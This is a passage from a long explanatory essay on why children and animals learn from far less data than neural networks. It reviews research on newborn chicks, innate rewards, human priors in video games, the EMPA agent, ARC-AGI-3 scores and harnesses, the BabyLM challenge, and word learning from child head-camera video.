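But a four-month-old infant has already seen a lot of moving objects. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, estimate that a newborn animal awake half the time takes in about 430,000 images a day, if its visual system learns from ten images a second. At that rate, the infant would have seen about 50 million images.

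Alan Slater and colleagues ran the rod experiment on newborns in 1990 and got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces. In 1995, Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found that two-month-olds responded as if the rod were one object when more of it was visible. The difference could reflect learning over the first weeks, but it could also arise because newborns are poor at seeing smooth motion. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues made the rod jump between positions instead of moving smoothly, and newborns then responded as if it were one object. Neither the original result nor the newborns' failure therefore shows whether the expectation is innate or learned.

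### Chicks raised with a single object

To separate inheritance from early learning, researchers would have to control everything an infant sees from birth, which they can't do with children. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that monkeys, rats and pigeons are unsuitable too, because their young can't be raised without seeing a parent. Chicks can be raised without one and can walk on their first day.

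Pandey and colleagues describe an experiment by Justin Wood with 35 chicks. Each hatched in darkness and lived alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object it saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object, usually from a new angle, while the other showed an unfamiliar object. Compared pixel by pixel, the new views could differ more from what the chick had seen than the unfamiliar object did. The chicks still spent more time near the familiar object across all 11 new ranges of view.

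This is impressive after a week with one object, but the chicks needed the right kind of experience. In related studies that Pandey and colleagues review, chicks failed to recognise an object from new angles if it had moved too fast or too jerkily while they learned about it. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them. So the chicks don't seem to hatch with a finished ability to recognise objects, although they may well inherit a way of learning that relies on slow, smooth motion.

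Pandey and colleagues then asked how much built-in structure this learning needs. They recreated the chambers in a video-game engine, recorded video from a moving camera, and trained image networks on the unlabeled recordings. Networks trained with five different methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% at telling the two objects apart from new angles (guessing would score 50%). The networks were convolutional, so they applied the same small filters all over an image. This gives them an inductive bias before any training, as the scores for networks of different sizes show.

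| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, trained on the order of frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, trained on single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, trained on single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The largest network could do much of the task before any training on images of the chamber. The smallest could do almost none of it beforehand but could still learn it from the recordings. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) got chick-level results from transformers, which have no such built-in assumption about the layout of images. These networks learned by treating frames less than a third of a second apart as views of the same thing. This is evidence against the nativist premise that a newborn's experience is too poor to learn object recognition from, but it doesn't tell us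 what chicks inherit, because a chick could have inherited an ability that a network can learn.

The data comparison is also rough. Each transformer trained on 80,000 images, equal to about two and a quarter hours of looking at ten images a second, but it went through them 100 times. That makes 8 million presentations, while the researchers estimate that a chick sees about 3 million images in its first week.

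The test was also easier for the networks. In the main results, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each network, using labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of view. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one object from one range. The networks still did better than chance when the classifier's labelled pictures came from a single range. In another test, which used no labels, most of the networks reconstructed the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. That test is closer to the chicks' situation, but the networks only had to show a small difference in reconstruction error, whereas the chicks had to walk to the right screen.

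In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) did require their systems to move to the correct screen. They put 312 simulated agents in virtual chambers, where each chose its own movements for a million time steps. All the real chicks became attached to their object, compared with 37% of the agents. In the harder test, 87% of the chicks recognised the object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the view they had trained on.

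The agents' rewards may have handicapped them more than their very small networks did. All three versions earned reward for novelty, while a chick wants to stay near the one thing it knows. Similar image networks had already learned to recognise the objects from recordings, so at least some of the gap could come from the agents' rewards rather than their vision.

### Innate rewards

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks that rewards of this kind are a large part of what people inherit. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argued on Patel's podcast that evolution's more significant discovery was the brain's loss functions, the measures that the brain learns to improve. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a similar proposal in terms of hunger, pain, social signals, curiosity and surprise. These drives could help a child learn more from each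 hour by directing her attention to useful things and giving her feedback long before she achieves what an adult would call success.

The proposal also fits the capacity argument well, since a reward can take far less information to specify than the behaviour it produces. For example, an attraction to the first conspicuous moving thing it sees is usually enough for a chick to learn what its mother looks like, because that thing is usually its mother. The chick doesn't need to inherit a picture of her.

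More abstract drives are harder to explain this way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a 2025 interview that it is easy to imagine how evolution makes a smell attractive, since a sensor in the nose can be connected to a reward. But people also care about their social standing, which the brain can work out only after a lot of processing. He called it a mystery how the genome specifies such a desire. Imprinting suggests that a crude cue can start the process, but no one has shown that this works for something like reputation.

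The LessWrong post's best evidence for the proposal comes from curiosity. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so an agent that explores at random learns almost nothing. Agent57, a game-playing system that also rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on this game and 56 others. The added reward made the game learnable, but Agent57 still needed far more play than any person gets.

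According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes seems to doubt that rewards explain much of the gap in sample efficiency, and he attributes most of it to an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning. He has, however, written at length about innate drives, and people often associate him with Marblestone's view.

The post also replies that evolution found these rewards by testing them over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as a single trial. AI developers would have to replace that search with their own designs or with a lot of computation. The post expects simple drives such as curiosity to be easy to rediscover and more finely tuned ones to be hard. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a few innate rewards to be easy to build in, but developers wouldn't have to repeat the search if neuroscientists could work out what the brain rewards.

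### Whether evolution resembles pretraining

If people inherit this much, it may be unfair to compare a child with a network that starts from random weights. A network's training has to supply what an animal gets from both evolution and its own learning. For a similar reason, Zador suggests renaming supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, "supervised evolution". But he also points out that engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy all or most of its weights, while evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. That limit should favour general rules over particular facts.

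Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, accepts the comparison with reservations. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to give a network a starting point for learning other things. As an example of what evolution achieves, he described a zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth. He thinks DNA must somehow encode the weights for this, though he doesn't know how. Shuvaev and colleagues' method is one way it could work without a stored table. Karpathy also stresses that pretraining differs from evolution because it imitates text that people have written. It gives a model a lot of knowledge along with general abilities, and he suspects that models would be better off with less knowledge.

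Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doesn't think pretraining on text provides a proper starting point. He told Patel in September 2025 that a prior only makes sense if there is some truth to check it against. A language model predicts what a person would say, and in his view it has no goal in the world by which to judge it right or wrong. He also said that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, not by being shown the correct action. His objection is strongest against a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, and pretraining clearly helps models solve them, as a prior should.

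Sutskever sees some resemblance between pre-training and both evolution and childhood, but he doubts that inherited knowledge explains why people learn so efficiently. In the same interview, he granted that evolution probably helped people a lot with vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for millions of years. This could partly explain why teenagers learn to drive so quickly. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

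This is a good argument against inherited knowledge of particular subjects. Programming may still rely on older abilities, such as planning and keeping track of objects, so it isn't a test of the brain's learning method alone. If people have a better learning method, they inherited that too. It would fit in the genome much more easily than trained weights, just as the program that trains a language model takes up far less space than the finished model.

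## What happens when priors are removed or supplied

Researchers can't erase what a person already knows, but they can redraw a video game so that the knowledge no longer helps. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew one game in several ways and measured how much longer people took to finish it.

### Hiding what players know

In the original game, the player moves a figure up platforms and ladders, collects a key and takes it to a door. The game restarts if the figure touches an angry pink creature, lands on spikes or falls off the bottom. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible with the arrow keys, but didn't tell them the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version. Every version had the same layout and shortest route.

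| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Pictures mislead (the spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
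| No useful information about objects, their meaning, their uses or their similarity | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so the pictures had helped people guess the goal.

General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Apart from the last version, players took longest when they couldn't tell which blocks were objects, or when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to acquire these assumptions before they learn about particular kinds of object. However, the ranking comes from a single game and might differ in another.

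So many people gave up on the last version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve it only by memorising it. These players still had a lot of prior knowledge, since they knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left, and presumably that a game has a goal. When the researchers turned the original game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, people took close to 3 minutes, and they took about as long when the arrow keys worked in reverse. The researchers also built a version that combined the missing visual cues with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they found it extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. A person with no priors at all would probably need far more than 20 minutes.

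The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so the researchers tested one on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 inputs, or 6,500 when new textures hid what things were. A reinforcement-learning agent with an added reward for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs with or without the new textures. Hiding which things were objects, or where the figure could walk and climb, also made no significant difference to the agent. But the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to the inductive bias of its convolutional network.

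The agent needed over a thousand times as many inputs as people on the smaller game, while hiding all the visual cues in the full game slowed people down only about elevenfold. If people made about 3,000 inputs a minute in both games, they made about 60,000 in the 20 minutes they took without visual cues. The agent needed 67 times as many for an easier game. Visual knowledge therefore explains only some of the gap. The rest could come from the priors that players kept or from a better way of learning, and this experiment can't separate the two.

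Priors can also make people do worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### An agent with the right vocabulary

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite kind of test. They built an agent called EMPA that starts with a vocabulary for describing simple games, based partly on core knowledge. In this vocabulary, objects belong to classes, and the objects in a class may stay still, move in a straight line, wander, or chase or avoid something. Rules determine what happens when objects of two classes touch. For example, one may push, destroy or pick up the other. A rule can have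 a condition, so a door may open only for a player with a key. The player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class reaches zero.

EMPA has to find out which description fits the game it is playing. With only ten classes of object, the vocabulary allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. But if each observation ruled out half the remaining descriptions, about 125 observations would identify the right one.

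The agent repeats a cycle:

- It uses Bayes' rule to score possible descriptions by how well they explain what it has seen so far. All descriptions start out equally probable.
- It looks for two classes that it has never seen touch, and makes it a goal to bring them into contact.
- It uses the most probable description as a simulator and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches this goal or wins the game. During the search, it gives itself credit for partial goals and for getting closer to them.
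- It acts, observes the result and updates its scores.

In a game called *Bait*, for example, the player must push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. An agent that doesn't yet know what boxes do can plan a route to one just to touch it. If the box moves, the agent assumes every box will move the same way and can then work out in simulation how to fill a hole. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as quickly as the median person. Double DQN, a widely used deep reinforcement-learning method, took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and failed to solve the other three within a million.

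The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object was a plain block, and the colours varied from player to player, so people couldn't rely on recognising keys or monsters. The measure of efficiency was

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken).

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. The vocabulary alone didn't produce EMPA's results. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration, EMPA failed about as often as Double DQN.

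The test suited EMPA very well, though. The games were written in the same description language that EMPA uses, so its vocabulary fitted them almost perfectly. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It assumed that the same contact always has the same effect, which was safe in these games but often isn't elsewhere. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit the vocabulary less closely. Their experiment shows that good priors and planning that uses them can close a gap of a thousandfold or more on simple games. It doesn't show whether people's priors take this form, or how a machine could acquire such priors if no one wrote them down.

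### Training priors into a network

No one knows how to write a vocabulary like EMPA's for all of English. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to avoid this problem by training a neural network with a Bayesian model that favours some formal languages over others. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s.

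The method is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. The network practises on examples from a formal language drawn from the Bayesian model's prior. The training procedure measures how well the network has learned, then adjusts its initial weights so that the same amount of practice would have worked better. After many languages, the initial weights let the network quickly learn the kinds of language that are likely under the Bayesian model's prior.

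Like the Bayesian model, the resulting network could learn formal languages from few examples. It could also learn from ordinary English, which is too complicated for most such Bayesian models. It did better than a standard network on recursion, where phrases sit inside phrases of the same kind, and on priming, where a recent sentence affects what comes next.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that this method doesn't give the network a prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian learner uses its prior to score every hypothesis, however much data it has seen. Good starting weights only change where training begins, and the network then adjusts them as any other network would. Such weights count as a prior in the broader sense of what a learner assumes before it sees any data.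 But Well and colleagues also report that McCoy and Griffiths's network fits its examples too closely and generalises poorly to new strings, while true Bayesian learners don't. If so, the network may have learned to learn quickly without acquiring the preferences that make the Bayesian model's generalisations reliable.

Another approach is to train a language model on non-linguistic patterns before any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding one of a few symbols. At every step, a rule updates each cell based on the cells around it. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small network with random weights, so researchers can make as many rules as they like. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the grids it has seen. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used these grids in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* because ordinary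 text mixes reasoning with knowledge of the world.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of cellular automata before the usual text. This improved the models' later predictions of text by up to 6% and let them reach a given level up to 1.6 times as fast. A model with 1.6 billion parameters needs about 32 billion tokens for compute-optimal training, so the automata would add only about half a percent. They also report that the automata helped more than training first on an extra 1.6 billion tokens of good text.

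*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about this kind of training. In its experiments, repeating natural text was more useful than training on synthetic data, even when there was little distinct text to repeat. The models also gradually lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once training on text began. The paper rejects putting all the synthetic data at the start, but not using synthetic data altogether. These results make it doubtful that a short first phase gives a model a lasting prior. Even if Lee and colleagues' best figure of 1.6 holds up, it is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold or greater gap in language data between models and children.

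### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

Large models may also acquire useful priors from their ordinary training. One way to test this is to give them unfamiliar games and count how many actions they need. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 such games. In earlier ARC tests designed by François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 it has to act to find the rule. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, accepts a few key presses or clicks, and has no stated goal. The designers relied only on core knowledge and left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. In Dubey and colleagues' terms, they removed most of the semantic cues but kept the objects.

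Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, it ranked the people who had completed it by how many actions they took, and used the middle person's count as the baseline. If there were two middle people, it used the slower one. The score for a level is

(baseline actions ÷ system's actions)².

If a level has a baseline of 50 actions, about what people need for level 6 of a game called vc33, a system that also takes 50 actions scores 100%. It scores 69% with 60 actions and 25% with 100. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the score for a very fast solution to 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels also count more towards a game's score, with level 6 having six times the weight of level 1. The final result is an average over games, with a maximum of 100%.

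| Model | How it played | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official setup at release, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness, September 2026 | 99.9% |

The foundation tests companies' models on 55 semi-private games, which it doesn't publish. In a game with six levels, a model that completes only the first level at the baseline speed scores 1/21, or 4.8%. A model would average 0.50% if it did this in about one game in ten and completed nothing in the rest.

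A harness is the software that shows the game to a model, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness in the table lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, the other harness in the table, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compresses the history when it gets long. OpenAI had already tried these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), they let that model solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than one on the official leaderboard.

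TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. The harness had a large effect. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best standard score. The fair comparison with earlier models therefore uses Astra's standard score of 62.7%, which is still a very large rise in six months. But the adapter may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't have to write down every conclusion to remember it on the next move.

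Astra, running in the adapter at its highest reasoning effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve.

### What Astra brought to the games

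Some critics think the human baseline made the early models look worse than they were. Forum user momom2 compares the claim that people solve 100% of the games while AI solves under 1% to p-hacking, or choosing an analysis that produces the desired result. The baseline includes only people who completed a level, and "100% solvable" means that at least two people in ten finished each game. An average member of the public would score well below 100%. This is a good objection to the original headline, but it makes Astra's result more impressive, because Astra did better than the typical person who succeeded.

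The tests may also favour human vision. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people and AI systems received identical information, but people see the grid as a picture, while a system may receive it as 4,096 numbers. Dubey and colleagues' players became much slower when nothing on the screen showed which parts were objects, and a person who had to read a table of numbers would probably struggle too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3.

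The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception isn't what limits leading models. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one, so it could evidently use the grid as supplied. On a different game, it scored 0.0% both ways. But a hand-built harness can include advice on interpreting the grid, so the 97.1% score doesn't show that the model could have interpreted it unaided. If vision gives people an advantage, the low scores in March partly reflected the format rather than the models' ability to learn.

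Earlier training could have the opposite effect and make a model look like a faster learner than it is. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC test, the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is ARC's colour code, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the code. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It also thinks that companies, whether deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models hardly need to adapt to new ones. It therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. This prevents a model from remembering solutions, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. Astra's scores can't show whether OpenAI did so.

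The scoring also ignores how much computation a system does between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they completed. Counting only actions is reasonable in a test of sample efficiency, but it means a system can reduce the experience it needs by computing more, as EMPA does when it simulates many plans before taking a step.

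Astra's notes suggest that it played somewhat like EMPA. It recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand and used it to plan sequences of moves. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to search for routes through a maze, then added programs for fighting and for avoiding moving guards. It also checked its predictions against what happened. Unlike EMPA's developers, Astra's didn't hand-code a vocabulary for these games. Tsividis and colleagues had left open whether a machine could acquire such priors from experience. Astra's results suggest that a machine can do so for games with fixed rules, although much of Astra's experience was probably text and code that people had written.

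This supports the argument in the LessWrong post that a model with enough earlier training can adapt about as quickly as a person. However, the games are a limited test because their rules never change and each has a definite goal. They are also short. According to *VISTA* (2026), the people in the foundation's study had at most 30 minutes for each game, so the results don't measure how efficiently a model would learn a skill that takes a person months.

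## Training models on what a child sees and hears

Astra probably acquired its priors from far more text and code than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some researchers study what a network can learn from less data by training it on only about as much language or video as a child gets. They start from random weights, use a general learning method, and test for abilities that some psychologists think are innate.

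As in the comparison with chicks, a network's success at learning an ability shows only that the data were enough to learn it from. A failure is harder to interpret because the ability may require built-in knowledge, the network may be a poor learner, or the data may leave out something children rely on.

### Grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge applies this method to text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. At first they could repeat the text without limit, but in 2024 the entries that used more computation tended to do better. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, object that repeating the text hundreds of times is unlike a child's experience and favours well-funded teams. Since 2025, the rules have limited training to a billion words, counting repeats, or 100 million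 in the smaller track.

The organisers supply training text, but entrants may replace it with their own. In the 2025 version, only about 29 million of the 100 million words came from conversations with young children. The rest came from children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversations and Simple English Wikipedia.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best BabyLM entries with people and with related models.

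| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual people | | about 90% |
| People's combined judgements | | 96% |

GPT-2 learns only to predict the next word. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, also learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Training on ten times as much text improved its BLiMP score by only five points, so 10 million words seem to be enough to learn most of the grammar BLiMP tests.

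*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some BabyLM models do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They still do much worse than the Llama model on tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

GPT-BERT has also been hard to beat. In the 100-million-word track in 2025, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning new entry scored 58.4. The winner of the 10-million-word track scored slightly higher than GPT-BERT, 58.3 against 57.3, by hiding the words that were hardest for it to predict. Another entry was trained on story endings it generated, using a Llama model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity as rewards. It won the track for models that learn from a teacher, but Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in that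 track outperformed those in the ordinary 100-million-word track.

Many entrants have tried a curriculum, in which the model sees easy text before hard text, roughly as children do. They have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity. Warstadt and colleagues report that one such method brought a clear improvement in the first challenge, but Bazin and colleagues find no consistent benefit from orders that people choose in advance. Orders that depend on the model's own progress have had more effect, though it isn't clear that they resemble anything in a child's life.

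BabyLM models also don't reliably learn in context. The organisers considered giving them some tasks as prompts instead of fine-tuning them, but found that the models didn't respond to prompts well enough. Charpentier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the parts of a network that support in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of standard training. That is at least about twenty times as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard.

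The 2026 challenge added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a total of 100 million words. The organisers scheduled the workshop for late October, so final results aren't out yet. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in early May the leaderboard's best BLiMP score in any of the three languages was 80.75%, for English.

*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the multilingual model that ranked first at the time of submission. Edman and Fraser joined short snippets into longer passages, then used an existing language model to shorten the English text and translate it into the other two languages. These steps, along with a larger network that reads single characters, raised the average score on the public tasks from the organisers' 38.9 to 50.2. Joining the snippets accounted for more than half of the improvement.

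Most of the improvement came on tasks that the model was further trained for. Without that training, the English score rose from 56.4 to 61.4 and the Chinese score only from 51.3 to 52.9. Qwenfant's text also resembles what a child hears less than the original did, because the shortening removed hesitations, repetitions and some of the back-and-forth. The model that rewrote the text had trained on far more than 100 million words. Qwenfant is therefore better evidence that cleaner text helps a small model than that a child's own input is enough.

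### What these models show about syntax

BLiMP mostly tests grammar that appears in any large collection of text, but the linguist Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for innate grammar concerns patterns that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog can swim" into a question, a child could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules give "Can the dog swim?" They differ on "The dog that is barking can swim", where the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Children settle on the second rule. Chomsky argued that they hear too little evidence to learn such rules from data alone, so they must have an inductive bias specific to language.

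Small language models do badly on these patterns. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2, trained on 10 million words, scored 65% on a test of the constructions under debate. It scored barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Other networks, trained only on conversations with children, failed to follow the main-clause rule. They were also close to chance on sentences such as "Which letter did she burn without opening?", where "which letter" is the object of both verbs.

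In another test, researchers train a model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a", then check which rule it has learned. Most entries in the first BabyLM Challenge learned the superficial rule. The winner in the 100-million-word track showed only a weak bias toward the grammatical one.

Some researchers have claimed that language models refute Chomsky's argument. Bazin and colleagues reply that the BabyLM results don't support this, because models that learn from realistic amounts of text still fail on the patterns in dispute. They add that the failures don't prove children have innate grammar either. This seems right, especially since the models get only text. A child who hears a question may know from the situation what the speaker wants to find out, which could help her work out which verb belongs where.

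The comparison with children is also rough. Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, when Bazin and colleagues estimate they have heard 50 million words. That estimate is high if children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which would total 10 to 35 million by that age. BabyLM models may be trained on twice the 50 million words, with ten passes through the data, which gives them an advantage over children.

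The retrospective also finds little consistent difference between models trained on speech to children and models trained on adult text. In one comparison, GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of either children's conversations or Wikipedia, while in another it did better with a mixture that included speech to children. The paper suggests that models and children therefore learn differently. That conclusion is less secure, because researchers also disagree about how much children need speech addressed to them. Tsimane children in Bolivia, for example, hear very little of it.

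### Matching words to what is in view

To test whether a network can learn what words refer to, researchers need recordings of what children see while people talk. These recordings, called egocentric video, come from a small camera on the child's head. The SAYCam dataset has more than 400 hours of video from three children aged about 6 to 32 months. BabyView, a newer dataset, has more than 860 hours from over 30 children.

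In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network learned to associate some words with objects. The network used contrastive learning, which turns each picture and utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar if the picture and utterance occurred together, and less similar otherwise.

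Suppose someone says "Here's your ball", and the network must pick the matching picture out of three. If its similarity scores for the pictures are s₁, s₂ and s₃, it gives the first one the probability

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃).

If three pictures have equal scores, the one that accompanied the words has a probability of one in three. If its score is 2 and the others are 0, its probability is 79%. Training adjusts the weights to increase this probability. Over many utterances, "ball" should end up closer to pictures of balls than to pictures of anything else that was in view.

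The method has trouble when people talk about things the child isn't looking at. If a parent says "We'll go to the park later" over a bowl of cereal, training strengthens the link between "park" and cereal. The model can still learn a word the child hears often despite some of these mismatches, but it may not learn a rarer one. Lin and colleagues note that questions remain about how robust and general the learning in Vong's experiment was.

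The researchers measured how often speech and sight match. They used an existing network, trained on captioned pictures from the web, to score the similarity between each utterance and what the camera showed at the time. They then shuffled the utterances and scored them again. Their measure of alignment is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores, which is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

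The alignment was 0.012 for BabyView and 0.916 for photographs with written captions. Suppose every score were either high or low, and half of all scores were high. An alignment of 0.012 would then mean that 56% of the real pairs scored high, compared with 44% of the shuffled ones. With an alignment of 0.916, the figures would be 99% and 1%.

Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of network on similar amounts of data from four sources. One kind learned contrastively, and the other learned to produce the words that went with a picture. They tested each network on words from its own training data, and guessing would score 50%.

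| Training data | Alignment | Contrastive network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView, 863 hours | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Video from adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

A large contrastive network trained on web data scored 78.8% on the same tests. The BabyView networks therefore learned almost nothing about how words relate to pictures, despite training on about fourteen times as much video as Vong's. This doesn't directly contradict Vong's result, because the new tests are different and include rare words, sentence grammar and cartoons.

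To check that poor alignment was to blame, the researchers paired photographs with the wrong captions. The contrastive network's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three-quarters of the captions were wrong, and to 48.8% when all of them were. So mismatched language prevents learning, but the network could still learn a fair amount when only one caption in four was correct.

Either the child's speech matches the view far less often than that, or something else about the video also made learning harder. BabyView's utterances average 5 words, half the length of the captions, and video recorded by a moving child is often blurred. The shuffling experiment shows that poor alignment is enough to cause failure, but not that it is the only cause in BabyView.

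The networks learned something from each kind of input separately. A text network trained only on the BabyView transcripts scored 72.4% on tests of grammar and meaning on which guessing would score 50%. Adding the contrastive training with pictures lowered the score to 71.4%.

Video from a single child can also teach a network to tell objects apart. In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) tested a network that had learned from 194 hours of a SAYCam child's video. A simple classifier trained on the network's output identified which of 26 kinds of object was in a picture 73% of the time. But the classifier needed labels, and the pictures came from the same child's recordings. The networks in *EgoBabyVLM* mostly failed at a different task, learning which words go with which things.

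### Learning how objects move

Networks have learned much more about the physical world from the same kind of video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView video, which they equate to about three months of a child's waking experience. A world model learns to predict what happens next, often given an action. This one is "zero-shot" because it performs its test tasks without examples or further training.

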